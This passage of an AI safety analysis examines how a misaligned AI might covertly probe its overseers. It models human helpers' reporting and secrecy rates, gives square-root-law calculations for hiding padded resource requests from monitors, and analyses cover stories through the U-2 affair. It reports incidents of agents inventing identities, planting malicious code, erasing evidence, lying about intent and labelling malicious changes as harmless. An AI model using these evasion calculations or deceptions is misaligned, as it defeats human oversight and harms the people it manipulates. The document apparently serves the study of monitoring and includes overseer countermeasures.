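|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 33% | 4% |
| 15% | 10% | 60% | 22% |
| 15% | 5% | 75% | 42% |
| 15% | 1% | 94% | 82% |

A more persuasive AI might move from the first row to the second. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But donating is legal and respectable, so the AI's advantage may not be as large when it tries to get people to break a rule. The AI would also benefit from making people less likely to report it, which a donation experiment can't measure.

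The reports may not be independent either. If the AI sends everybody the same message, its wording may alarm many of them or none. Suppose the wording is equally likely to give each person a 20% chance of reporting it or no chance at all. The average is still 10%, but the chance of at least one report from ten people falls from 65% to 45%. However, colleagues who each thought a message harmless may become suspicious when they compare notes.

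Human conspirators face the same risk. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) quotes a paper on accounting fraud, which notes that a conspiracy is easier to detect partly because someone the conspirators approached may report it.

### The UK institute's tests of July 2026

Some of the best evidence on how people react when an AI approaches them comes from the *Incident Report* (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The report covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted hacking challenges with open internet access. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

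In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub, where a human maintainer has to approve changes. The agent researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, a GitHub user also publicly identified the malware. The agent then removed evidence from the code's history, claimed it had included the malicious part by accident, and timed further endorsements to look independent.

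An invented supporter can't refuse to help and can't tell anyone about the plan, so the agent avoided two of the risks of a human intermediary. But it still needed a real person to approve the code, and pressing that person drew more attention to the agent.

The agent also sent messages and files directly to people to get them or their AI coding tools to run the code. One member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment.

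These people noticed that something was wrong, but AISI found out through its own security monitoring. On 28 July, three days after the activity began, the monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The people the agent had approached probably couldn't tell which organisation was running it, so they had no obvious way to warn its overseers. In the formula for repeated approaches, *r* is the chance that the overseers hear about an approach, and it can be close to zero even when almost everyone refuses, as long as nobody knows whom to tell.

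The agents were trying to solve the challenge, and AISI gives no sign that they were probing. AISI warns that it saw only a few such events, under unusual conditions. A faulty prompt had led some agents to believe that they couldn't succeed within the rules, though others broke the rules even with correct instructions. Nobody had specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people. According to the technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

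### The email that another agent vetoed

In the Hugging Face case, according to METR, one agent found a working email login on a machine that the agents had broken into. It considered emailing the owner of a restricted dataset a polite request for access, but worried that this might count as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access to something. It asked the other agents to consent or veto. One vetoed the email as social engineering and unwanted contact, and the first agent complied.

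The agent that objected had found the exposed Hugging Face logins and developed the first successful attack on the company's servers. It apparently considered manipulating a person worse than breaking into a computer. This is only one case, and the Mythos 5 agent in AISI's test did not show the same restraint.

Other agents asked for access to restricted datasets through Hugging Face's ordinary request system. A few requests succeeded, and others got no reply. One agent chose a stolen account that looked well established because its request would be more likely to get approval. Any dataset owner who approved such a request unknowingly helped the agent, and the site's record would name the account's real holder, who knew nothing about the request.

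### How long helpers keep a secret

Once a helper has agreed, the AI also has to worry about whether he will stay quiet. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how long a group of people can keep a secret. If each of *N* conspirators has a probability *p* of leaking it in a given year, deliberately or by accident, the chance that at least one does so is

*φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

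Grimes treats *φ* as the expected number of leaks a year. The chance of exposure within *t* years is then

*L* = 1 − exp(−*tφ*).

He estimated *p* from three exposed secrets, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each came out.

| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Estimated chance of a leak per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
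| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Misleading forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

At the lowest of these rates, up to 2,531 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure, but only 502 could keep it for 25 years. An AI would probably need far fewer helpers. For ten people over five years, the formula gives about a 0.02% chance of exposure at the lowest rate and 1.2% at the highest. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ross makes the similar but more general point that arguments of this kind can't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members.

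These percentages are very uncertain. Hagen objects that Grimes could use only secrets that came out, since nobody can count the ones that didn't. Grimes concedes that this may make his leak rates too high. But he also counted whole workforces as conspirators, which makes the rates too low. If only 300 of the 30,000 people at the National Security Agency had known about PRISM, the estimated rate would be about 100 times higher.

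Hagen also discusses an objection by the philosopher M Dentith, who points out that none of the three secrets came out through a conspirator. The people who exposed them worked for the institutions involved and had discovered the wrongdoing without taking part in it. A helper's colleagues may therefore endanger an AI's plan as much as the helper does.

The mathematics has problems too. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one comment calls Grimes's input values "completely unsupportable" and another describes several of the equations as flawed. When Grimes lets the conspirators die off over time, for example, his calculated probability that the secret has leaked rises and then falls, which is impossible because a leak can't be undone. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), avoids this by adding up the risk over time.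 Both versions still limit the expected number of leaks to one a year, however many people know the secret. Neither problem makes much difference for a stable group of ten.

A more serious difficulty is that the model doesn't fit an AI's unwitting helpers. Grimes counts only people who know about the deception, and assumes that they generally try to conceal it. A contractor who thinks he opened a cloud account for a marketing trial would add nothing to *N*, although he might mention the job to anybody. Mentioning it does no damage until somebody connects the job with the AI, but then he can reveal everything he knows about it at once. The model also assumes that people leak independently, but a news story about AIs hiring contractors could make many unwitting helpers look through their old messages in the same week.

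The model also doesn't apply to people the AI is still sounding out, because they haven't agreed to keep a secret. A 10% chance that a person reports an approach is about 24,000 times Grimes's lowest estimate of the chance that a conspirator leaks in a given year. Both numbers are rough, but the gap is so large that recruiting a few helpers would probably be riskier for an AI than relying on them to stay quiet.

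An AI may not need its human intermediaries to stay silent for long. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies succeed even though they are later exposed. An AI that used a contractor to learn whether anybody checks small payments could act on the answer the following week. If the contractor told somebody a year later, the overseers would learn about the probe too late to stop the plan, though they could still use the evidence against the model.

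### Whether other AIs make safer allies

Another AI may be less likely than a person to report an approach. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face case for agents that considered alerting people to the misconduct around them. It found between three and six, which is less than 0.5%, and none did. An AI analyst that reviewed these cases gave three main explanations: some agents thought reporting wasn't their task, some saw no easy way to reach a person and didn't look for one, and some took their concerns to the other agents instead. One, for example, saw a private key in a log and posted on the message board calling for urgent containment.

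This doesn't show that AIs in general would keep quiet. The agents were copies of two models from one developer, working on the same kind of task, so their silence is much weaker evidence than 1,300 independent observations would be. They also had no obvious way to make a report. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes tests in which Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed journalists or the authorities when it found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, had the means to send messages and had instructions to act boldly. The model was reporting people in those tests, and it might be less willing to report a copy of itself.

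Even if an AI ally doesn't report an approach, it may be riskier to approach than a human. Its developer can monitor its messages, its actions and often its chain of thought, while an employer can't read a contractor's thoughts. If a monitor recognised 10% of approaches between AIs, ten approaches would carry the same 65% risk of detection as ten approaches to people who each report with probability 0.1. The risk is much lower when nobody is monitoring, as in the Hugging Face case.

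AISI saw an agent recruiting other agents in public. The agent left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. Anyone else, including AISI's staff, could have read the offer.

An AI also has to know that a possible ally is what it claims to be. The Hugging Face agents' message board let agents post under each other's names, and on 13 July one did so by accident and set off an action it hadn't intended. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, which let readers check that two messages came from the same author. At least 19 agents posted the keys needed to check their signatures, and together they sent 429 signed messages. But a signature couldn't show who the author was, so an overseer could have joined the board, posted a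 key and signed every message while pretending to be a willing ally. At least one agent also appears to have trusted a signature without checking it.

AI helpers can improvise as badly as people. One agent on the board announced a risky action and invited objections, then went ahead when nobody replied within about 40 seconds. An AI trying to keep a probe secret would have little control over a helper like that.

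### What identity checks can reveal

An AI has no identity documents of its own, so to open a bank account it would have to use a real person's or company's identity, or a false one. Banks check their customers' identities mainly to prevent money laundering and fraud. In the United States, a bank must record a new customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, and keep these details for five years after the account closes. If an AI paid a helper, investigators could trace the payment to a person they could question. If the AI used a stolen identity, the real owner might notice and complain.

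Many online services ask for much less. The Mythos 5 agent created several identities on GitHub, where an email address is generally enough to open an account. Hugging Face's checks seem to have worked better. The site rejected some of the OpenAI agents as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server, and OpenAI has seen no evidence that any of them opened an account. But the agents had already found real customers' logins, so they could get in without opening new accounts.

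Checks on payments are also better at finding large or unusual transfers than small ordinary ones. A $20 payment from a company to a contractor looks like thousands of others, and the bank has no reason to ask whether an employee or an AI agent arranged it. The bank may have the contractor's details, but a developer usually can't get them without a court order or help from the police.

If an AI asks a contractor to open a cloud account with his own passport and card, the hosting company's identity check will correctly identify him as the customer but won't reveal who asked him to open the account. Investigators who start from the company's record will learn about the AI only if he kept the messages or they can trace the money he received.

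## Noise: hiding a probe in random variation

An AI that works alone has no contractor who might keep its messages, but its acts are still logged. It could try to make each probe so small that it passes for ordinary variation. Agents rarely do similar jobs in exactly the same way, so overseers have to tolerate some differences. But an overseer can average many acts together, which tends to cancel out random differences but not deliberate departures in the same direction.

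### How small departures add up

Suppose an agent runs experiments for a research team and requests computing time for each one. Its requests average 100 hours, with a standard deviation σ (a typical distance from the average) of 10 hours. The agent starts adding a small amount, δ, to every request, partly to keep the surplus and partly to see whether anybody objects. The overseer knows the usual average and σ, and wants to know whether the requests have shifted.

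If the variation follows a bell curve, a request that is *x* hours above the usual average has a likelihood ratio whose natural logarithm is

δ*x*/σ² − δ²/(2σ²).

When the agent really is adding δ, *x* averages δ, so the logarithm averages δ²/σ² − δ²/(2σ²), or δ²/(2σ²). Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. After *n* independent requests, the evidence against the agent averages

*n*δ²/(2σ²).

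To keep this number constant as *n* grows, the agent has to shrink δ in proportion to 1/√*n*. The total it takes, *n*δ, then grows only in proportion to √*n*.

An overseer who accused agents at random would have a false alarm rate and a miss rate that add up to 1. Suppose the agent wants the two rates to add up to at least 0.9 even if the overseer uses the best possible test. Over 100 requests, it can add 15 minutes to each and gain 25 hours of computing time in all. Over 10,000 requests, it can add only a minute and a half to each, so its total gain is just ten times larger, at 250 hours. If the agent kept adding 15 minutes to each of the 10,000, the overseer could catch it 89% of the time with a false alarm rate of 11%.

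A total of 0.9 is a strict standard, and the agent can relax it when probing is rare. If only one agent in a million is probing, the overseer needs a likelihood ratio of about a million before an agent is as likely to be probing as not. Over 10,000 requests, the agent could take about 5,250 hours before the evidence typically got that strong. The total would still grow only as √*n*.

If the overseer investigated sooner, at a probability of 0.1%, the 5,250 hours would fall by only about 30%, because the evidence depends on the square of δ. Halving σ would reduce them by 50%. Part of the variation comes from the work itself, so an overseer can often lower σ by comparing each request with requests for similar experiments.

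### The square-root law of covert communication

The best-known theorem of this kind comes from radio. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) imagine that Alice wants to send Bob a message without a warden, Willie, noticing that she is transmitting. Bob and Willie both receive her signal mixed with random noise. If Alice and Bob share a long enough secret beforehand, and Alice knows a minimum level for Willie's noise, she can send a number of bits proportional to √*n* in *n* uses of the channel while Willie does hardly better than chance at detecting her. If the number of bits grows faster than √*n*, then as *n* increases either Willie becomes almost certain to detect her or Bob can't read the message reliably. Willie can detect her by measuring the average power he receives, without knowing how she encodes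 the message.

Unlike the agent's extra hours, Alice's signal goes up and down in a pattern that only she and Bob know, so Willie can't find it by averaging. He has to look at its power, which is the square of its size, and Alice must reduce that power in proportion to 1/√*n*. Bash and colleagues also describe a version in which she keeps her signal's strength fixed but transmits in only about √*n* of the *n* time slots.

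A similar law applies to steganography, which hides messages inside files such as images. Someone can safely change only about √*n* of a file's *n* elements. According to Bash and colleagues, both laws hold because the evidence grows with the square of a small departure. In *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (2015), Wang, Wornell and Zheng extended the radio result to many other kinds of noise. But the 2019 survey *Low Probability of Detection Communication* mentions an exception for messages carried by the timing of items in a queue, where Alice can send at a constant rate if she and Bob share enough secret key.

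The law applies to probing only by analogy, because the theorem is about sending a message, whereas a probing AI is trying to learn something. Radio noise is also much more statistically regular than an agent's requests, which may all increase together when a big project starts. And the AI needs no partner to share a secret with, though it does have to remember which of its acts were probes.

An overseer can use that memory as evidence of the probe. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 requests and adds 10 hours to about 20 of them, chosen at random. If the overseer doesn't know which 20, its false alarm rate and miss rate again add up to about 0.9. If it finds the list, perhaps in the agent's memory file or chain of thought, it can average those 20 requests alone, and both rates could be about 1.3%.

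### What noise does to the experiment

Noise also makes the result of a probe harder for the AI to detect. Suppose the AI wants to know whether larger requests go to a person for review, which would add 10 minutes to the average approval time. Approval times vary by about 30 minutes, and the AI knows the usual average from its ordinary work. If it averages *k* trials, the typical error is 30/√*k* minutes. To reduce the error to 5 minutes, half the effect it is looking for, it needs 36 trials. In general, this standard requires 4 × (noise ÷ effect)² trials, so if approval times varied by 60 minutes, the AI would need 144.

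The AI also has to hide those trials. If it can hide 20 larger requests in 10,000, and the number it can hide grows with the square root of the total, hiding 36 would take about 32,000 requests and hiding 144 would take about 518,000. Doubling the noise in the approval times therefore quadruples the number of trials needed and makes the whole experiment sixteen times as long.

Spreading the extra hours evenly would be worse. If the delay grows in proportion to the extra time requested, the information the agent gets is proportional to the sum of the squares of the extra amounts. Twenty requests with 10 extra hours each give a sum of 2,000, while 10,000 requests with an extra minute and a half each give 6.25. Making more requests wouldn't help, because the agent would have to make each addition smaller, which would cancel the gain. An agent can accumulate resources through a small, steady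 surplus, but such a surplus is nearly useless for measuring a response that depends on the surplus's size.

Overseers can add to this noise on purpose, for example by delaying some approvals at random, though this would delay honest users too. The agent could also make its own requests more erratic to hide the larger ones. Since it knows what it asked for, this wouldn't make its results noisier. But an overseer can measure the spread of the requests as easily as their average, much as Willie measures power.

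*Covert Online Decision Making* (Chang and Bloch, 2023) is closer to strategic probing than the radio theorem is. In its model, an agent tries to identify an unknown fact about a system. At each step, the agent either does nothing unusual, which teaches it nothing, or chooses one of several probes. The agent and a watcher each get a noisy observation of what happened, and the watcher tries to tell whether the agent is probing at all.

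An unwatched agent's chance of reaching the wrong conclusion can fall exponentially with *n*, the number of steps, but if the agent has to stay hidden, the chance falls exponentially only with √*n*. If the chance of error is 10% after some number of steps, taking four times as many could reduce it to roughly 0.01% for an unwatched agent, but only to about 1% for a hidden one. To stay hidden, the agent probes in a share of steps proportional to 1/√*n* and prefers less visible probes. In one example, an unwatched agent divides its trials equally between two options, while a hidden one uses the less conspicuous option more often.

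Chang and Bloch prove that the agent can perform as well as this, but they rule out better performance only for certain kinds of strategy. Their agent also knows how each probe will look to the watcher. An AI probing to find out how closely people watch it would usually lack that knowledge, so it couldn't calculate how much probing was safe.

The limit also requires that no mixture of probes looks exactly like innocent behaviour, and Wang and colleagues need a similar condition. Suppose an honest agent sends half its requests to each of two servers, and the overseer records only which server received each one. An agent with a probe for each server could use them equally often, leave the same record, and probe as much as it liked. An overseer can make this harder by recording more about each request, since a mixture that matches the normal pattern of servers may not match that of files or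 times.

Other researchers have studied how to hide the purpose of an experiment from an observer who sees every question and answer. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) considers a learner that questions an unknown function through an intermediary it doesn't trust. The learner wants to hide both the function and its own intentions. *Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) describes the goal as preventing the observer from efficiently learning any more about the function than it could from random examples. The paper also studies a weaker version that divides the questions among several servers and protects the learner unless all the servers pool their records. An overseer who collects every customer's logs would defeat that version.

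Covert learning has limited use for the kinds of probe discussed here. It leaves the questions visible, so an overseer who rarely sees such questions would still notice them. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) adds that the protection is meaningful only when learning from random examples is computationally hard. A rule that sends requests above 500 hours to a person is easy to learn that way. The overseers already know the rule because they wrote it, so the AI would mainly need to hide its interest in it. A series of requests just above and below 500 hours could reveal that interest.

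### When the overseer doesn't know what is normal

All these limits assume a known baseline, which AI developers often lack. A new model version may request more computing time simply because it runs longer experiments. Suppose the overseers' estimate of the new version's average has a standard error of 2 hours. Collecting more requests after the release can't remove this uncertainty, because an honest change and a deliberate one raise the average in the same way. The table compares what the agent can hide in each case if the best test's error rates must still add up to 0.9.

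| Requests | Extra hours it can hide if the baseline is known | Extra hours it can hide if the baseline is uncertain by 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 250 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 500,000 |

If the baseline is uncertain, the agent can add about half an hour to every request indefinitely, and the total grows in proportion to *n*. Radio engineers found the same thing: *Covert Communication in Continuous-Time Systems* (2020) credits Lee and colleagues and Che and colleagues with showing that Alice can send a number of bits proportional to *n* if Willie is unsure how noisy his receiver is. Those results assume that the noise level stays constant, so Willie can't tell whether he is measuring noise or a signal.

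Goeckel and colleagues replied in *Covert communications when the warden does not know the background noise power* that Willie can learn the noise level by comparing many periods, in some of which Alice may be silent. This often restores the square-root limit. In the computing example, if the overseers have 10,000 requests from the new version that they know are honest, they can estimate its average to within about 0.1 hours. The agent could then hide about 350 extra hours over the next 10,000 requests, compared with 5,000 before.

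It is hard to know whether a baseline set of requests is honest, because a version that padded its requests from its first day would have padded the baseline too. But if a model behaves well in tests before release because it suspects that people are checking, those tests give overseers a clean baseline for its later behaviour, provided the test tasks resemble its real work. The developer can also give the old and new versions the same tasks and investigate any differences in their requests, though a difference wouldn't prove that the new version was probing.

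Overseers can also look for a pattern that doesn't depend on the baseline. In *Covert Communications under Environmental Uncertainty on a Continuous-Time Channel*, Gillani, Sobers and colleagues gave Willie a detector that looks for the regular rhythm of an ordinary digital signal. When Alice is silent, its reading tends towards zero however strong the noise is, so Willie can choose a threshold without knowing the noise level. This restores the square-root limit. If Willie measured only power, Alice could still send at a constant rate.

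The proof covers only signals with a regular rhythm, which an AI's probes may not have. But experiments tend to have some structure. An agent trying to find out how large a request can be before a person steps in may make larger and larger requests until somebody questions one, then go back to smaller ones. An overseer could check whether the size of each request depends on the response to the previous one, without knowing how large the requests should be on average.

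Other activity can also provide cover. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) adds a third transmitter that produces varying interference. Alice can then keep her power constant as *n* grows and stay hidden even if Willie uses the best possible detector. On a busy computing system, other users' changing demands might similarly hide an agent's requests. But Gillani and colleagues cite later work in which Willie cancels the interference and detects Alice. An overseer who knows how much work each team has scheduled could likewise subtract the expected demand and look for an unexplained surplus.

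The overseer may also not know when to look. *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2014) points out that its authors' original law assumes Willie knows when Alice would transmit, which is often untrue. An overseer who tests an agent's requests every week, with a 1% false alarm rate each time, has about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. To bring the yearly chance down to 1%, the overseer has to raise the weekly threshold from about 2.3 standard errors above the average to about 3.6. An agent that probed in only one week could therefore hide about 50% more probing in that week, a much smaller gain than it gets from an uncertain baseline.

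### Probes that can't be made small

Some probes can't be scaled down. An agent can ask for only an extra minute and a half of computing time, but it either asks a contractor an improper question or doesn't. Likewise, if it opens a payroll file to see whether anybody objects, reading only a small part still counts as opening the file.

An AI can still hide such an act among similar acts by honest agents, but this becomes harder as honest mistakes become rarer. If confusing folder names cause most of those mistakes, the developer can make the act much harder to hide by renaming the folders.

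Thresholds can also force a probe to be large. Suppose requests above 150 hours need a person's approval, and the agent wants to learn how carefully people check them. It has to ask for more than 150 hours, because padding a 100-hour request by a few minutes wouldn't trigger the need for approval. A 150-hour request is 5 standard deviations above the agent's average. If honest requests follow a bell curve, fewer than one in three million would be that large.

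Real requests probably don't follow a bell curve that far from the average. An unusually demanding project might need 200 hours, and if several such projects came up each month, a false request of the same size would be much less conspicuous. The overseer would then have to ask what the project was and whether it needed the time.

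## Cover stories and tests that look like ordinary work

An agent that had asked for 200 hours of computing time as a probe would need false answers to those questions. A cover story is a false explanation meant to make an act look like ordinary work. To be as convincing as the true explanation, it has to fit everything the overseer can check. If the agent claims that a researcher needed a large simulation, the researcher should remember asking for it, the simulation should have run for about 200 hours, and there should be results.

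The overseer can compare the two explanations with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of her findings if the act was a probe divided by their probability if the AI's story is true. The story works as long as this ratio stays close to 1. Suppose each detail of a true story matches the records 95% of the time, because honest agents and record keepers also make mistakes, while each detail of the AI's well-prepared false story matches 80% of the time. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84, and a mismatch has a ratio of 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4, so it takes about eight matches to cancel one mismatch.

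If the details are independent, a false story has only an 11% chance of passing all ten checks, compared with 60% for a true one. But a false story that passes all ten will cut the overseer's odds that the job was a probe to less than a fifth of what they were. The AI could offer fewer details, but the overseer can ask for more, and an honest agent could usually explain what a 200-hour job was for.

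Matching details are much weaker evidence that a project is real if they come from the same source. If the agent wrote both the project plan and the results file, the two will probably agree whether or not the project was real.

A false explanation can be stronger evidence against the agent than the original act, because an honest agent has no reason to lie. But it isn't proof, because language models sometimes invent explanations without any plan, as METR's AI analysts did when they reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

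### A false identity or a false reason

The CIA's *Spy Glossary* defines *cover* as "a false identity or explanation for actions", which includes two kinds of deception. GPT-4 was mainly lying about its identity when it told the TaskRabbit worker that it had a vision impairment. An agent that admits to opening the payroll file but claims it was looking for a sales figure is lying only about its reason for opening it.

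A developer can usually tell from its own logs which agent acted, so an AI inside the developer's systems mostly needs a false reason for what it did. A false identity is more useful with a hosting company or a contractor, which may not know that an AI is involved. One matching record can expose a false identity, as happened when OpenAI found the stolen credentials among its agents' files. A false reason is often harder to disprove because the same act can serve several purposes.

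The International Spy Museum's *Language of Espionage* says that a spy's cover must fit the spy's background and presence in the area. For an AI agent, the assigned task provides much of that background. An agent that prepares the payroll can open the payroll file without a cover story, but an agent that maintains the sales database would need one.

The Mythos 5 agent in AISI's test used both kinds of deception. It invented identities to press a maintainer to accept its code. It later claimed that it had included the malicious part by accident, which wouldn't explain why it invented the identities.

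### The U-2 cover story

The American cover story for the U-2 spy plane also combined a false identity with a false reason. Officially, the civilian space agency NASA was using the planes to study the weather, but in fact the CIA was using them to photograph the Soviet Union. Dulles (1960), in *Statement by Mr. Allen W. Dulles to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee*, testified in secret as the CIA's director that U-2s really did carry out weather research, which NASA publicised, and that this gave the spy flights "natural cover". One U-2 had photographed the eye of a typhoon from several miles above it.

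On 1 May 1960, the CIA pilot Francis Gary Powers took off from Pakistan for Norway. According to the Office of the Historian's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960*, his route crossed 2,900 miles of Soviet airspace. A Soviet missile brought him down near Sverdlovsk, in the Ural Mountains.

Dulles testified that the CIA had to say something quickly, because failing to report an overdue plane or search for it would have looked suspicious. The agency had prepared a cover story years earlier. On 2 May, the commander of a base in Turkey announced that a U-2 on a research flight was missing and that the pilot had reported trouble with his oxygen. Searchers went to look for the plane in eastern Turkey.

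On 5 May, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his forces had shot down an American plane, but he didn't mention the pilot. NASA responded with a longer version of the story. *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting*, a chronology of the affair, records that NASA described the plane as one of ten U-2s doing weather research around the world. The next day, a State Department spokesman denied that the United States had ever deliberately violated Soviet airspace.

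On 7 May, Khrushchev revealed that Powers was alive and had confessed. Osprey Publishing's *Sunday Photo The 1960 U-2 Incident* quotes his admission that he "deliberately did not say that the pilot was alive and well" in his first report. The table compares the cover story with Khrushchev's evidence.

| Part of the American story | What the Soviets had | What American officials knew or believed |
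|---|---|---|
| The plane was studying the weather | Its aerial camera | The plane's destruction device was too small to destroy everything |
| The pilot blacked out from lack of oxygen | The pilot, alive and uninjured | The pilot was probably dead |
| The plane drifted across the border | Wreckage about 1,200 miles inside the country | The plane was probably deep inside the Soviet Union |

The Americans' biggest mistake was about the pilot. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U-2 Down*, they believed that neither he nor the plane could survive a fall from such a height. But they had reasons to doubt the cover story before 7 May. A CIA chronology filed with Dulles's testimony indicates that officials knew it would be hard to blame a navigation error for a flight so far into the country. They thought the story would be most believable if the plane was destroyed, the pilot was dead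 and the Soviet government moved the reported crash site closer to the border to hide from its own people how far the plane had got.

In ADST's *The U-2 Spy Plane Incident* (2015), an oral history, a State Department official recalls that he was still working on an announcement with Dulles when a news report of NASA's statement arrived. He thought the statement was "obviously way wrong" because they knew roughly where the plane had come down. But Dulles told the senators that the CIA and NASA had prepared the press releases together after consulting the State Department.

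The Americans also had to keep adding to the story. After NASA told reporters that it had grounded the U-2s for equipment checks, the CIA told the unit in Turkey to stop flying and give the same reason if anyone asked. According to Andrews, writing for the History channel, officials hurriedly painted NASA's insignia on another U-2 and showed it to reporters. But the pilots had orders, if the Soviets captured them, to tell the truth about anything their captors could already see from the wreckage, and they were allowed to admit that they worked for the CIA. So if Powers survived, he could expose the weather story by following his orders.

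The press releases, the search and the painted plane all supported the story, but American officials controlled all of them. One more American record would have added little, because the records that could disprove the story were in Moscow. An AI might similarly make its own log, project notes and messages agree, and still not know what records a bank or a contractor had kept.

Khrushchev's two days of silence also gave the Americans time to commit themselves to details that he could disprove. An overseer can do the same by asking an agent for its explanation before revealing which records she has. Khrushchev had less success with false evidence. On 6 May, the Soviets released photographs of wreckage from a different plane, perhaps, Dulles thought, to convince the Americans that the U-2 had been destroyed. Experts quickly recognised it as parts of an old Soviet fighter.

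### Misleading labels in the Hugging Face case

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 used much shorter cover stories. According to METR, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository. It titled the change "Draft: CI diagnostics" and described it as temporary. CI, or continuous integration, is the automatic testing of new code. Another agent labelled a malicious configuration file "standalone metadata test".

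Such labels might get past an overseer who only skims a list of changes, because engineers give many harmless changes equally dull titles. That overseer would be relying on descriptions the agent wrote. The labels wouldn't help much against an overseer who read the code.

METR thinks the agents chose these labels to look harmless, but its AI analysts found only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding detection by people. The agents reasoned much more often about getting past automated checks. METR warns that its scans could have missed a few clearer cases. OpenAI's researchers were also running monitors for severe deception, and when METR spoke to them, they hadn't finished but had found nothing notable so far.

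The agents may have been imitating the style of ordinary code changes, which are common in language models' training data. A label written from habit would mislead a reader just as much, but the chain of thought would contain no plan to deceive people.

AI reviewers may also be too generous. When METR asked a second AI analyst about the "diagnostics" change, the analyst suggested the first one might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the other agents and might have believed the repository's owner had approved too. But the other agents were taking part in the attack, so their approval didn't make the label honest.

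The agents put far more work into a different false account, meant for the scorer. But a calculated flag earlier in an agent's transcript would contradict even a convincingly staged permitted attack. Some agents could change logs on their own machines, but they correctly concluded that a scorer would probably use a different record. Even when agents made a command appear to do something it didn't, their preparations remained visible in their transcripts.

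### Learning from assigned work

An AI wouldn't need a cover story if it did only its assigned work, did it honestly, and noted which acts people questioned. This would be a natural experiment, in which the observer learns from differences he didn't create. In London in 1854, for example, the physician John Snow compared houses that got their water from two companies, one of which had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage. He counted 37 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among that company's customers and 315 among the other's. Snow hadn't chosen anyone's water supply, so he had done nothing to the households that they could have noticed.

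Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, and the accountants question some of the payments. If the agent pays every invoice as an honest agent would, its payments are equally probable whether or not it has a hidden plan. Each payment has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so do a million of them together. Unlike the padded computing requests, these payments contain no small departures from honest behavior that could add up.

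Strictly, this is passive observation, because the agent would have made the same payments anyway. It becomes probing if the agent uses its discretion to learn more. Suppose the agent is allowed to pay two $150 invoices from the same supplier separately or together. If it combines them to see whether anyone questions a $300 payment, it is probing. Each choice would look innocent on its own, so an overseer could detect the habit only by comparing many such choices with those of honest agents.

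A natural experiment may need a lot of data. Suppose the accountants normally question 2% of payments, but only 1% when one of them is on leave. To measure this difference with a standard error of half a percentage point, the agent would need about 1,200 payments from each period. It can't collect this data faster without changing how it works.

### What ordinary work can't teach

Ordinary work doesn't normally include the forbidden acts that matter most to a power-seeking AI. If accountants question none of 3,000 routine payments, the AI can be about 95% confident that they question fewer than one in 1,000 payments of that kind. But it has learned almost nothing about how they would react to a payment into an account it controls. To use the routine payments as a guide, it would have to assume that the accountants treat both kinds alike, when they have every reason to treat them differently.

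Honest mistakes are sometimes an exception. If innocent agents open a forbidden file in 0.01% of sessions, a million sessions will contain about 100 such mistakes. An AI that could see what followed each one might learn how often anybody investigates. However, the overseers would see the same mistakes and could fix the cause. They might also go easier on an agent whose reasoning showed it was confused. Some of the most serious acts, such as copying a model's parameters to an outside server, would hardly ever happen by mistake.

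Ordinary work also makes it hard to separate one cause from another. If the largest payments usually go to new suppliers, the agent can't easily tell whether the accountants are reacting to the amount or to the supplier. It could find out by making a large payment to an old supplier, but if its work doesn't call for one, it would have to wait or create one. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) mentions the same difficulty for agents that are only trying to get better at their jobs, since raw logs often don't make it obvious what caused what.

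A coincidence can also look like a pattern. After two large waves of computer restarts, one of the Hugging Face agents assumed that the next would come after a similar interval and got others to hurry their plans. METR found that no wave came at the predicted time. Two waves give only one interval, which isn't enough to establish a pattern.

Silent monitoring could also mislead an AI that only watches, because the AI might think nobody had questioned a payment when the accountants had quietly reported their suspicions to the security team.

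### Memory and shared notes

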